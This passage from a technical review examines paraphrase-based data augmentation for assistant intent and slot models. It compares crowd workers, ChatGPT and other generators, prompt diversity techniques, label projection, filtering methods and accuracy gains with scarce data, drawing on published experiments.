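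The main experiment used the Snips commands and treated each of their seven intents in turn as the new feature. The table shows results for the new intent, averaged over 210 runs. Every method except the one in the first row adds five sentences per seed. Diversity is 0 when all the paraphrases of a seed are identical and approaches 1 as they share fewer sequences of words.

| Training data for the new intent | Slot values kept whole | Diversity | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 |
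|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeds | – | – | 88.1 | 52.1 |
| Seeds plus five copies of each | 100% | 0 | 90.5 | 63.6 |
| Seeds plus beam search | 96% | 0.52 | 90.6 | 62.9 |
| Seeds plus shuffling and beam search | 97% | 0.59 | 88.7 | 63.1 |
| Seeds plus random sampling | 77% | 0.84 | 92.0 | 63.4 |
| Seeds plus shuffling and random sampling | 88% | 0.88 | 91.3 | 64.7 |

Copying the seeds (second row) adds no new wording, but it makes the new intent less rare in the training data, and this alone raised slot F1 by more than 11 points. Beyond copying, the best paraphrases added only 1.1 points to slot F1 and 1.5 points to intent accuracy. Comparing paraphrases only with the unaugmented seeds would have made nearly all of the gain appear to come from new wording.

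Random sampling also improved intent classification more than slot filling. An alarm request that loses "am" is still a good example of the intent but a worse example of a time.

A second experiment used German requests from the logs of a commercial assistant. The researchers simulated the launch of five features with 500 seeds each. With shuffling and random sampling, intent accuracy on the new features rose by an average of 9.1 points, with gains from 4.8 for weather forecasts to 12.5 for switching appliances on and off. Slot F1 rose by 1.4 points. According to the researchers, this gain was smaller because the model had already learned most of the slots from the many existing features. Accuracy on existing features barely changed in either experiment.

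The German gains are larger for intents, but the experiment did not compare paraphrases with copied seeds, so some or all of the gain may come from repetition rather than new wording. The seeds were also real requests, which a company does not have before it launches a feature.

### ChatGPT in place of crowd workers

Prompted language models need neither paraphrase pairs nor training on the developer's data. Cegin and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of ChatGPT, for their 2023 repeat of the taboo-word study.

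They kept the original intents, seeds and rounds of collection. They prompted the model to rephrase a sentence five times and, in a separate instruction, to act as a crowd worker who earns a living by paraphrasing. They set the temperature to 1 and penalised words that the response already contained. With 13 responses for each of the 30 seeds, every round produced 1,950 paraphrases. In the taboo version, the prompt also listed the words that Larson and colleagues had banned for their workers.

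| Collection | Sentences after cleaning | Distinct words | Mean tree edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, plain instructions | 5,649 | 946 | 13.7 |
| ChatGPT, plain instructions | 5,170 | 1,218 | 19.0 |
| Crowd, taboo words | 5,941 | 1,487 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT, taboo words | 5,143 | 1,656 | 18.4 |

ChatGPT used more distinct words than the crowd in fewer sentences, but about 10% of its plain output was duplicates, compared with 7% of the crowd's. The earlier doubts about the crowd figures also apply to these comparisons. ChatGPT's sentences were longer on average, which may explain part of its lead in tree edit distance.

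Banning words widened ChatGPT's vocabulary but did not make its sentence structures more varied, although it had done so for crowd workers. ChatGPT still used a banned word in 9% of sentences when three words were banned and in 17% when six were. The researchers removed those sentences.

One of the researchers read every ChatGPT paraphrase beside its seed and judged all of them valid, though the judgments were sometimes lenient. For the intent of asking about opening hours, ChatGPT wrote "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?", but staff usually arrive before a bank opens. Results also depended heavily on the model. Falcon-40B, an open model of the same period, sometimes answered the seed instead of rewording it, as when it responded to "When is the bank open" with "Which bank do you mean?". After duplicates were removed, 23% of its plain paraphrases were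 still invalid.

Generating about 36,000 paraphrases with ChatGPT cost about $3 in fees, while collecting 23,730 sentences from crowd workers cost about $1,180. Each crowd sentence therefore cost about 600 times as much as a ChatGPT paraphrase, not counting the time the researchers spent checking the output by hand.

Cegin and colleagues compared crowd and ChatGPT paraphrases as training data. They took seed sentences from five public sets of requests and collected paraphrases with zero, two, four and six banned words. They trained one BERT classifier on the crowd's paraphrases and another on about as many from ChatGPT, then tested both on the human-written sentences that had not served as seeds. The last column, taken from the appendix, gives results for a classifier trained on the original datasets.

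| Dataset | Trained on crowd paraphrases | Trained on ChatGPT paraphrases | Trained on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (navigation requests) | 72.7 | 76.5 | 96.6 |
| ATIS (flights) | 79.5 | 87.6 | 99.9 |
| Liu (home assistant) | 93.8 | 93.6 | 97.1 |
| CLINC150 (many subjects) | 95.4 | 98.1 | 96.5 |
| Snips (voice assistant) | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.8 |

ChatGPT's paraphrases were clearly better than those from crowd workers on Facebook, ATIS and CLINC150, and the two did about equally well on Liu and Snips. ChatGPT's advantage depended partly on the classifier. With a support vector machine, which is not pretrained on general text, its lead on ATIS disappeared, and on Facebook it scored 60.4% against the crowd's 66.7%. On CLINC150 it still led by nearly eight points.

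Cegin and colleagues did not train a classifier on the seeds alone. The last column can't serve as this baseline, because the original data contain thousands of sentences (about 19,400 for Facebook), while the paraphrases came from between 8 and 50 seeds per intent. The results can therefore show which source of paraphrases works better, but not how much either adds to the seeds. They call the test data out-of-distribution, but the seeds came from the same five datasets, so the test is closer to one on familiar wording than one on the language of new users.

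The researchers also report that about 5% of the paraphrases were odd in style, usually because they were very formal, and that ChatGPT avoided slang and ungrammatical sentences. However, *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that people write less politely and formally to language-model assistants than to human agents. Their messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality.

ChatGPT also never varied names. It kept "NY" in every paraphrase, while crowd workers easily changed it to "New York". A classifier trained on such paraphrases is exposed only to the names in the seeds, which could matter a good deal for requests about songs, places or people.

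Finally, ChatGPT may have seen the five public datasets during training. Fewer than 1% of the paraphrases matched a sentence in the original data, and the researchers removed these. That rules out simple copying, but ChatGPT could still have learned how the datasets' writers usually phrase a request.

### Taboo words, hints and chaining in prompts

Crowd workers write more varied sentences when the task pushes them to, and Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same devices work on language models. For *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, they used five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on six datasets, two of which (ATIS and Facebook) contain requests to assistants. Each run began with six seeds per label and a plain prompt for five paraphrases of each. A second round then used one of four prompts:

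- the plain prompt again;
- the plain prompt with three taboo words;
- the plain prompt with three *hints*, which are the most unusual first-round paraphrases of the same seed;
- the plain prompt applied to unusual first-round paraphrases as new seeds (chaining).

For the alarm request, a hint might be "get me out of bed at five am this week". The model receives this hint as an example but still paraphrases the original seed. In chaining, it would paraphrase the hint instead.

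Taboo words increased the number of distinct words in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, usually by 2% to 10%. The researchers call this increase statistically insignificant, but an increase in every combination is hard to attribute to chance, so a small but real effect seems more likely. Hints and chaining had no consistent effect on vocabulary.

The ranking changed when the researchers trained classifiers on the paraphrases. Hints were the only method that reliably improved accuracy over the plain prompt, by 0.6% to 2.5% for BERT and by 1% to 11% for Mistral, a larger language model. The table counts the statistically significant differences from the plain prompt in 20 comparisons per method (five generators, two datasets of assistant requests and two classifiers).

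| Second-round prompt | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo words | 1 | 5 |
| Hints | 4 | 0 |
| Chaining | 0 | 0 |

Those five were the only significant losses from taboo words in the study. On news and sentiment, taboo words brought nine significant gains and no losses. This may be because an intent often depends on one or two words, so banning them produces sentences that few users would write, while a news article contains many other clues to its subject. The researchers suggest a different weakness, which is that some banned words had nothing to do with a given seed because they were chosen for each label as a whole.

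Banning three random words instead of the most informative ones made little consistent difference to accuracy, and combining taboo words with hints did worse than using either alone. The method that added the most vocabulary did not produce the best classifiers.

A language model that repeatedly paraphrases its own output tends to alternate between two wordings, whereas a chain of crowd workers drifts steadily from the seed. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this cycle and finds that with GPT-4o-mini it persisted even at a temperature of 1.5, while higher temperatures produced nonsense.

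Asking for more paraphrases at once has little effect on how much each one differs from the seed. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) compared requests for two, five and ten paraphrases and found no significant difference in closeness to the original. Radliński and colleagues found almost the same word difference, about 0.82, whether GPT-4 wrote one paraphrase per request or several. Requesting several at once can still reduce duplicates, because the earlier ones are in the model's context.

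A newer technique, *verbalized sampling*, asks the model to list several answers with a probability for each. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes it as the leading way to diversify output by prompting. Most of its benefit may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all the answers, using questions with many correct answers. After 100 answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had covered 93.8% of the possibilities with verbalized sampling and 92.4% with the plain request. GPT-4o did worse with verbalized sampling, covering 87.2% against 92.8%. These tests involved listing facts, so the results may not hold for paraphrasing.

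### Temperature and the sameness of newer models

Raising the temperature effectively increased the variety of output from Jolly and colleagues' small network, but it does less for current language models because they have been trained to act as assistants. *PRISM* (2026) calls this effect of the training *mode collapse*, in which repeated samples from a model fall into a few familiar forms.

Under the temperature formula, a small adjustment cannot undo this. If training has raised the score of "could" as a first word to 10 points above that of "wake", then at a temperature of 1 the model chooses "wake" about once for every 22,000 times it chooses "could". At a temperature of 2, the ratio is about one to 150, but many unsuitable words also become more likely throughout the sentence.

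*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested this on versions of one open model, OLMo, at different stages of training. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the similarity among stories from 99.2 to 76.9 for the version that had learned only from example answers, but had no appreciable effect on the others. Top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the likeliest words, had no consistent effect. New stories were still much alike when a model was shown its earlier ones and told to avoid them.

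*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) makes temperature look more useful. The variety of words was reasonably close to that of human writing at a temperature of 1.0 but lower at 0.5 to 0.7, and settings of 1.1 to 1.3 produced nonsense. The two findings are compatible because a text can use a normal range of words and still resemble every other text the model writes on the same subject. Variety between texts matters more for augmentation, since paraphrases of the same seed are useful only if they differ from each other.

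Newer models are not necessarily better in this respect. Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers on six aspects of vocabulary. All four models differed from the human writers on every aspect, and the newer o4-mini and GPT-4.5 differed the most. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites four studies that found less varied vocabulary in language-model output than in human writing.

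These results seem to contradict ChatGPT's lead over crowd workers in 2023, but the two comparisons used different human baselines. Crowd workers paid five cents to reword a sentence stay close to the original, so their paraphrases are a low baseline for variety. People who write freely, as users of an assistant do, vary their wording more.

### Which paraphrases to keep

A language model can write thousands of paraphrases for a few dollars, so developers have to decide which ones to train on. The first step is to discard the mislabelled ones. In *How DDAIR you?*, for example, Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026) find generated utterances that are closer in meaning to another intent than to the intended one and have the model rewrite them. There is only weak evidence for the obvious next step, which is to choose the most varied of the valid paraphrases.

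Inoshita compared eleven augmentation methods on seven datasets of news, reviews, questions and emotional comments. The share of distinct texts in the added data barely correlated with the classifier's score, while a tendency towards longer texts correlated with lower scores. The methods differed most where some labels were very rare. The table shows results for 28 emotions, some with as few as three examples. The score is F1 averaged equally over all labels.

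| Added data | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.182 |
| Paraphrases by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | 0.237 |
| Back-translations | 0.277 |
| Random word edits (EDA) | 0.277 |
| Real sentences of the same label, picked by similarity | 0.292 |

The best method repeats real training sentences, chosen to lie between other examples of the same label, instead of writing new ones. Copied seeds also did well in the experiment by Jolly and colleagues, and both results suggest that much of augmentation's benefit for rare labels comes from correcting the balance between labels. The methods performed almost equally on the three datasets with balanced labels. None of the seven datasets includes requests to assistants, and a larger model might have written better paraphrases.

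Wang and colleagues obtained better results with their 2025 system, DoAug, by selecting both the paraphrases and the sentences to paraphrase. They trained a small language model to prefer, among five paraphrases of a sentence, the one furthest from the original in meaning space. They also scored the training sentences by how much a classifier could learn from them, discarded the least useful, and paraphrased only the most useful.

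On twelve datasets of 1,200 examples, none of them about intents, DoAug raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 10.5% relative to no augmentation. Taboo prompts, the most elaborate prompts, raised it by 6.8%, only slightly more than random word edits (6.7%). Hints gave 6.4%, back-translation 6.3% and plain ChatGPT paraphrases 5.6%.

DoAug's success depended more on its choice of sentences to paraphrase than on its steps to make the paraphrases varied. In a test with the older model GPT-2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original data alone gave a score of 50.0%, and the full system raised it to 56.3%. Without the two steps that favour distant paraphrases, the score was 55.5%. When the system paraphrased randomly selected sentences instead of the most useful ones, the score was 50.9%.

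Selection can also reduce the amount of training data. The method in *Less is More* (2025) needs 6.7% of the data, compared with 17% for an earlier method, and still outperforms its baselines.

Current practice often combines the oldest method, word substitution, with the newest, language models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) augments survey questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which first writes paraphrases that vary the sentence structure. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, filters them, keeping up to five that are similar enough to the original and still fit its answer options. For the word substitution, GPT-5.6 Sol then suggests synonyms for the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which gives 20 more versions of each question.

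Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adam's Law* for keeping the most common wording when there is no budget to train on everything. They score a sentence by the geometric mean of its words' frequencies, so one rare word lowers the whole sentence's score. "Wake me up at five am" therefore scores higher than "rouse me at five am". They reason that common wording appears more often in a language model's training data and is easier for the model to process.

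Their tests on mathematics problems support the premise. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the problems in common and in rare words, and human annotators confirmed that the meaning had not changed. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common words and 63.6% of those in rare words, and Llama 3.3 solved 88.8% and 80.5%. If the goal is robustness to wording, however, this is a reason to keep some of the rare versions, because the models fail on them more often.

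## Keeping labels correct when the wording changes

A paraphrase helps only if the seed's label still fits it, and the further a generator moves from the seed, the more often the label is wrong. In the Snips experiment by Jolly and colleagues, random sampling kept only 77% of slot values intact. If slots fail independently, a paraphrase of a two-slot request would keep both values about 59% of the time, and a paraphrase of a three-slot request would keep all three about 46% of the time.

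Sentences that stay close to the seed examples are more likely to keep the right label, but they can be less useful for training. In *Data Augmentation for Intent Classification with Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*, Sahu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to write utterances for given intents at several temperatures. Higher temperatures produced more sentences that did not fit the intent, while at lower temperatures the model tended to repeat its examples. Classifiers learned most from sentences written at a temperature of about 1.0.

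Inoshita's benchmark suggests a similar tension for emotion and topic labels. Methods that added text with a broader vocabulary tended to produce better classifiers (a correlation of 0.51). But language-model methods did worse than reusing real sentences by the widest margin on labels with 20 to 250 examples, which Inoshita attributes to generated sentences that belong under a different label.

### How a paraphrase loses its label

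The table shows five kinds of label error, with examples from Jolly and colleagues, Sahu and colleagues, and *VWEN* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of small language models that paraphrase Vietnamese. The last row is a translation.

| Error | Seed or intended label | Generated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning drifts to a neighbouring intent | "music likeness" (an opinion about a song) | play a song with the word honey |
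| The sentence fits no intent | "music likeness" | i am a lover of painting |
| A constraint is lost | closest movie theatre with no time for sergeants | is the closest no time for sergeants at the movie theatre |
| A slot value changes | please play the newest music by evil jared hasselhoff | play the newest music by evil jared |
| The generator answers the question | Which sea separates Naples and Algiers? | Naples and Algiers share a single sea, the Red Sea. |

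In the third row, the paraphrase makes "closest" describe the film "No Time for Sergeants" instead of the cinema. A paraphrase of the alarm request could make a simpler error by leaving out "this week". The intent label would still be correct, but a slot model would have a date label with no words to attach it to, and a semantic parser would learn to put a date in the program when the user gave none.

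*Error Types in Transformer-Based Paraphrasing Models* includes repetition and bad grammar among the mistakes in 5,880 machine paraphrases for chatbots. These mistakes can leave the label correct, as crowd workers' grammar mistakes do.

If a paraphrase generator answers a question instead of rewording it, the example is unusable. Nguyen trained versions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model on ViSP, a large collection of Vietnamese paraphrases in which only 0.2% of the inputs are questions. When asked to paraphrase questions, these versions returned something other than a question 16–26% of the time, usually a statement asserting an answer. The rate was 23% before this training, so ViSP didn't cause the problem, but it didn't fix it either. Models trained on a collection that included question paraphrases made this error less than 1% of the time. Including questions in the generator's training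 data can therefore prevent most of these errors.

### Sahu and colleagues on closely related intents

Sahu and colleagues gave GPT-3 the name of an intent and ten real examples of it, and the model continued the list. It wasn't rewording a particular sentence, so a new sentence didn't have to keep the details of an old one. The researchers then trained a BERT classifier on the real and generated sentences together.

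Of the four datasets, CLINC150 and Snips have fairly distinct intents. HWU64, with 64 intents for a home assistant, and Banking77, with 77 kinds of question to a bank, have many intents that are hard to tell apart. The table gives accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model. For the last row, a classifier trained on the full original datasets relabelled the generated sentences.

| Training data | CLINC150 | Snips | HWU64 | Banking77 |
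|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten real examples per intent | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| With random word edits (EDA) | 92.7 | 92.5 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
| With GPT-3 sentences | 94.1 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 83.6 |
| With GPT-3 sentences, relabelled | 95.1 | 97.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 |

GPT-3 clearly beat random word edits where the intents were distinct, but not on HWU64 or Banking77. Relabelling the generated sentences added 6.7 points on HWU64 and 5.3 on Banking77, compared with about one point on the two datasets with distinct intents. The sentences were therefore useful, but wrong labels had cancelled most of their benefit. However, the relabelling classifier had learned from thousands of human-labelled examples, so a developer with ten examples per intent could expect smaller gains.

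The same classifier measured *fidelity*, the share of generated sentences that it assigned to the intended intent. In Banking77, fidelity was lowest for "topping up by card", at 33%, where GPT-3 often wrote about failed payments instead, as in "My last attempt to top up didn't seem to work, any success?" In HWU64, the classifier assigned only half the sentences for "music likeness" to that intent, and many of the rest were requests to play music. These figures probably overstate the problem a little, because the classifier misclassified 6–7% of real test sentences in these two datasets and may do worse on unusual ones. Some sentences also suit two intents, such as a complaint that a top-up by credit card had failed.

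Generated sentences that fit no intent also taught the classifier to accept requests it should turn away. CLINC150 includes requests that the assistant doesn't support. A classifier trained on the ten real examples recognised 50% of these, but adding GPT-3's sentences lowered this to 27%, and relabelling those sentences raised it to 41%.

Telling the generator about the other intents did not help. When Sahu and colleagues listed all 150 intent names in the prompt for a smaller GPT-3 model, fidelity was 28% and the classifier's accuracy was 86.3%, below the 90.3% it reached without generated data.

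Using GPT-3 as a filter was more successful. For three easily confused intents in each dataset, the model received ten labelled examples of each and classified the generated sentences. Discarding the sentences it did not assign to the intended intent raised fidelity from 60% to 73% on HWU64 and from 57% to 66% on Banking77.

On HWU64 the filter cut 468 sentences to 371. These counts and percentages imply that it removed 84 of the 186 wrongly labelled sentences, fewer than half, and only 13 of the 282 correct ones. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which intents the generator will confuse. Sahu and colleagues did not train a classifier on the filtered sentences, so the filter's effect on classifier accuracy is unknown.

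### Why slots are harder than intents

An intent label applies to the whole sentence, so a developer can copy it to the paraphrase unchanged. Slot labels apply to particular words, and those words can move, change or disappear. This is the running example with its labels:

| wake | me | up | at | five | am | this | week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | – | time | time | date | date |

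Suppose the generator returns a good paraphrase with the same intent and slots, in which "five am" has become "5 in the morning":

| this | week | get | me | up | at | 5 | in | the | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| date | date | – | – | – | – | time | time | time | time |

Software has to work out the second row of labels from the first table, a step called *label projection*. Copying the labels by position puts "time" on "up at", the fifth and sixth words. The spelling match that Jolly and colleagues used scores each pair of words by how many characters must change to turn one into the other, relative to their length. This works well for "this week", which moved without changing, but fails for the time. "Five" and "5" have no character in common, so their similarity is 0, while "five" scores 0.25 against each of "me", "in" and "the". "Am" scores 0 against "morning"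 and 0.5 against "at". The procedure can leave a word unmatched, but it cannot find the right match here.

*When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) found such mistakes in augmented data for Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. Projecting labels by position misaligned them in about 15% of the back-translated examples for finding names, a task that resembles slot filling because a model must mark the exact words. In Fongbe, text written by a language model lowered scores for finding names by 1.81% but raised them by 0.33% for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The paper attributes the difference to generated examples that split names or merged neighbouring ones.

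In a University of Gothenburg thesis, *Enhancing NLU with Paraphrasing in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Xue (2025) found the same divide in dialogue systems. Xue used language models to paraphrase training data for small models, with requests from Banking77 and from MultiWOZ 2.2, which contains conversations about services such as restaurant and hotel bookings. Paraphrases improved intent recognition most when data were scarce, but slot labelling gained little because the labelled words no longer matched the new sentences. Slots with a limited set of values, such as food type and price range, held up better than times and locations. This is plausible, since users who want a cheap restaurant will usually say "cheap" but can express a time such as five in the morning in many ways.

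### Placeholders, copying and label projection

The safest remedy is to replace the slot values with placeholders before paraphrasing, so that the seed becomes "wake me up at [TIME] [DATE]". The generator might return "[DATE] get me up at [TIME]", and a program then puts "this week" and "five am" back with their labels. A paraphrase that has lost a placeholder is easy to detect and discard. The developer can also fill the placeholders with new values, such as "half past six" and "on friday".

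A generator that is given only a placeholder cannot reword the slot value, so the slot model gets no examples like "5 in the morning" unless the developer supplies them. The new wording may also not fit the original value. If the generator writes "on [DATE]" and the original date was "this week", the result is "on this week".

Under copying constraints, the generator can read the values but must reproduce them. Jolly and colleagues built a network that could copy words from its input, and they discarded sentences that had lost a slot completely. Requiring every word of a value such as "five am" to survive would be stricter, but it would reject "5 in the morning" along with true errors such as a missing "am". A program that converts times to a standard form can tell these apart, since "five am" and "5 in the morning" both become 05:00, while "five" alone is ambiguous.

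The third remedy is to let the wording change freely and use a language model to project the labels onto the new text. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) gives the model the original text with its labels and asks it to label the new text. The model can match "five am" with "5 in the morning", which matching by spelling would miss. It is more likely to make errors at the edges of a slot, for example by including "at" in the time.

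A language model may also return words that aren't in the sentence, such as "5 am" when the sentence has "five am". *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that prevents this by forcing the model's output to match the input text. The method cannot by itself distinguish two identical stretches of text. In "move my five am alarm on monday to five am on tuesday", the answer "five am" could refer to either time. Asking the model to say whether it means the first or second occurrence helps but does not always work.

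### Filtering a batch of paraphrases

Even with these precautions, some labels will be wrong, so developers usually filter the output, starting with the checks that take the least work. The table gives invented examples of good paraphrases of the alarm request that each step might discard.

| Step | What it should remove | Good paraphrase at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate check | copies and near copies | wake me at five am this week |
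| Embedding similarity | sentences far from the seed, or closer to another intent | i have an early flight, get me out of bed at five am this week |
| Trained classifier or language-model judge | sentences with a different meaning | i need to be up at five am this week |
| Human sample | remaining errors, by showing how common they are | everything, if one bad sample makes the developer reject the batch |

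Nguyen started with 341,294 candidate sentence pairs, mostly paraphrases, and used simple rules to reduce them to 296,081. The rules removed copies of the input, outputs of abnormal length, sentences too similar to the test data, and near duplicates, which were the largest group removed at 30,474 pairs. Removing duplicates is mostly harmless, but repetition alone can help rare intents, so a developer should check afterwards that each intent still has enough examples.

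Near duplicates are also hard to define. Many systems compare embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and treat two sentences as duplicates if their similarity exceeds a threshold. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.95. This merges "Need help with password" with a message that begins "Forgot my password" (0.963). That makes sense when grouping customer complaints, but it would remove a useful wording from training data. The threshold also merges "Please reset my account" with "Reset password for account" (0.976), which may be different requests. Nguyen's embedding model scored genuine paraphrases between 0.95 and 0.99, so Nguyen counted two sentences as duplicates only if their syllable sequences were also similar.

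Similarity filters can also fail by removing paraphrases whose wording differs too much from the original. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two sentences word by word, favours shared words. A threshold of 0.8 would have removed all of Nguyen's most heavily reworded paraphrases, so Nguyen set it at 0.3 to remove only nonsense.

A better use of embeddings is to compare a generated sentence with every intent instead of with just one seed. Castillo-López and colleagues average the embeddings of each intent's real examples and flag a generated sentence if the nearest average belongs to another intent. They compared keeping the flagged sentences, dropping them, and having the language model rewrite them up to three times. The table shows F1 for classifiers trained on five real and ten generated sentences per intent, with Mistral 7B as the generator. The third dataset contains conversations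 with a hospital receptionist robot and has eight broad intents, such as "inform" and "request".

| Flagged sentences | Banking77 | CLINC150 | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 71.1 | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| Dropped | 70.5 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Rewritten | 71.6 | 85.3 | 77.3 |

Dropping the flagged sentences improved results considerably on the hospital data, where two of the three embedding models flagged more than 40% of the sentences, but it hurt results on the other datasets. With only two real examples per intent, dropping lowered scores by 5.5 points on Banking77 and 7.9 on CLINC150. An average of two sentences represents an intent poorly, and dropping also leaves some intents with far fewer examples than others.

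Many of the flagged sentences probably had correct labels. For example, "What places accept payments with my banking card?" was written for the intent "card acceptance". The filter matched it more closely to "supported cards and currencies", although a person would probably accept the original label.

Rewriting avoids the imbalance, but it added 27–82% to the generation cost and can make sentences blander. For example, the model's first sentence for the intent "affirm" was "Yes, I can help with that", which was too close to the intent "offer help", and after two rewrites it became "Absolutely".

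### Entailment models, language-model judges and human samples

The next step is to check meaning directly with a model. Nguyen used an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and kept only pairs in which each sentence followed from the other. The two-way test catches lost constraints. For example, "wake me up at five am" follows from "wake me up at five am this week", but not the reverse. This step rejected about 30% of the remaining pairs and was the most effective part of the pipeline. When asked for a bold paraphrase, a model trained on filtered pairs both changed the wording enough and kept the meaning 71% of the time, compared with 54% for a model trained on unfiltered pairs.

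The entailment check wrongly passed 60–68% of the cases where the ViSP-trained models turned a question into a statement, because it treated a question and its answer as equivalent. It also rejected many good paraphrases. About half of the pairs it rejected in both directions were mislabelled.

Nguyen suggests checking that a paraphrased question is still a question. That would work for a question-answering system but be too strict for an assistant, whose users can ask for the same alarm with a command, a question ("can you wake me up at five am?") or a statement.

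Language-model judges can follow more detailed instructions, and their results depend heavily on how strict those instructions are. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used one to compare a model's description of what a user wanted with a person's. When the prompt asked for close agreement with the person's wording, the judge favoured near copies and rejected correct paraphrases. The final prompt therefore told the judge to accept any description of the same underlying goal. Even then, the judge agreed with a domain expert on 64% of 100 comparisons and with a second person on 51%. There were three possible verdicts, so some of the disagreement may be over whether a match was good or only decent.

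A person should then read a random sample, including some of the rejected sentences. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) describes one way to do this when cleaning existing datasets. Three language models vote on each label, and a person checks 500 of the examples where the vote and the original label disagree. If more than half of the original labels in that sample are correct, the researchers recover some of the disputed examples. Without this step, the cleaned data would contain only examples that language models can easily label.

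A sample of rejected paraphrases can be used to estimate how many good sentences a filter has discarded, but not to identify all of them. If 30 of 100 rejected paraphrases are correct, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%, so a batch of 10,000 rejected sentences would probably contain at least 2,000 good ones.

### Why the discarded sentences matter

Sentences that a classifier gets wrong may be the most useful for training. In *Mini-DA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an intent classifier on four-fifths of their data, tested it on the rest, and had GPT-3.5 write new examples only for the utterances it got wrong. On a subset of Banking77, they augmented 28% of the utterances and reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 86.4% when they augmented everything and 80.5% with no augmentation. They chose when to stop by looking at the test set, which slightly inflates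 the result, but accuracy was at least 85.3% in every round.

Yang and colleagues look for sentences where the classifier disagrees with the label and treat them as the best ones to learn from. A classifier-based filter deletes such sentences. Both can be reasonable, because Yang and colleagues start from human-labelled sentences, where a disagreement usually means that the classifier is wrong. With a generated sentence, the label could equally be wrong, and the filter cannot distinguish a mislabelled sentence from a correctly labelled one with unusual wording.

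People can tell these intents apart, and there are often few enough disputed sentences for them to read. The GPT-3 filter rejected only 97 sentences for the three HWU64 intents. Readers can also correct a label instead of deleting the sentence. For example, they could move "play a song with the word honey" from "music likeness" to "play music".

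## Accuracy gains when labelled examples are scarce

Paraphrases with correct labels usually help most when a developer has about 5 to 20 real examples per label. With 100 per label, paraphrases may add almost nothing. *STA* (2023) proposes its own augmentation method, and its results for two older methods show this pattern. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT classifier on one of the paper's text-classification tasks.

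| Real examples per label | No augmentation | Random word edits (EDA) | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.5 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| 20 | 68.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| 50 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| 100 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 |

Both methods added 5 points at 20 examples per label and 0.2 points at 100. Results varied by four to six points between runs at the smaller sizes, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the gain clearly declines after it. Back-translating ten real examples added 4.8 points, while collecting ten more real examples added 5.6.

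These gains were measured on familiar wording, against a model trained only on the seed examples. A model trained on repeated copies of the seed examples can also beat that baseline.

### Amazon's experiments on live requests

*Paraphrase Generation for Semi-Supervised Learning in NLU* (Cho, Xie and Campbell, 2019) tested paraphrases on five features of Amazon's assistant, simulating the period before launch. The only training data for each feature were requests that a program generated from a grammar. A trained rewriter produced up to 50 paraphrases of each request.

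The researchers labelled each paraphrase with the assistant's current model, rather than copying the seed's label, and kept it only if the model's confidence exceeded 0.9. They then retrained the model on the old and new sentences together. The filter accepted "Announce that supper is ready" and rejected "Declare that supper is ready". A model can still learn from a sentence that it already labels confidently. For example, if it is confident because of "announce", it can learn that "supper" also occurs in announcements. But, like other classifier-based filters, this one tends to reject unfamiliar wording.

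The researchers tested on 1,300 to 2,700 live requests per feature, so the results reflect how real users phrase requests. They measured the semantic error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra intents and slots divided by the number in the correct interpretation. As a control, they replaced the paraphrases with an equal number of copies of the original data. The table shows the change in error rate relative to a model trained without paraphrases or copies.

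| Feature | Paraphrases added | Copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | −19.0% | −7.9% |
| Quotations | −3.5% | +0.6% |
| Playlists | −5.3% | −8.7% |
| Donations | −5.1% | −6.2% |
| Chat | −17.4% | −9.5% |

Paraphrases clearly beat copies for three features, but copies did better for playlists and donations. On average, paraphrases cut errors by 10.1% and copies by 6.3%, so repetition alone could account for more than half of the average gain.

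To simulate the period after launch, the researchers added increasing amounts of labelled user requests. With this added data, paraphrases reduced errors by 0.6% to 22.7%. Applying the same labelling method to real, unlabelled requests from live traffic reduced errors by 4.4% to 25.1% and worked much better than paraphrasing for quotations, playlists and chat. Using both reduced errors by 8.0% to 35.7%. The researchers did not test copies at this stage.

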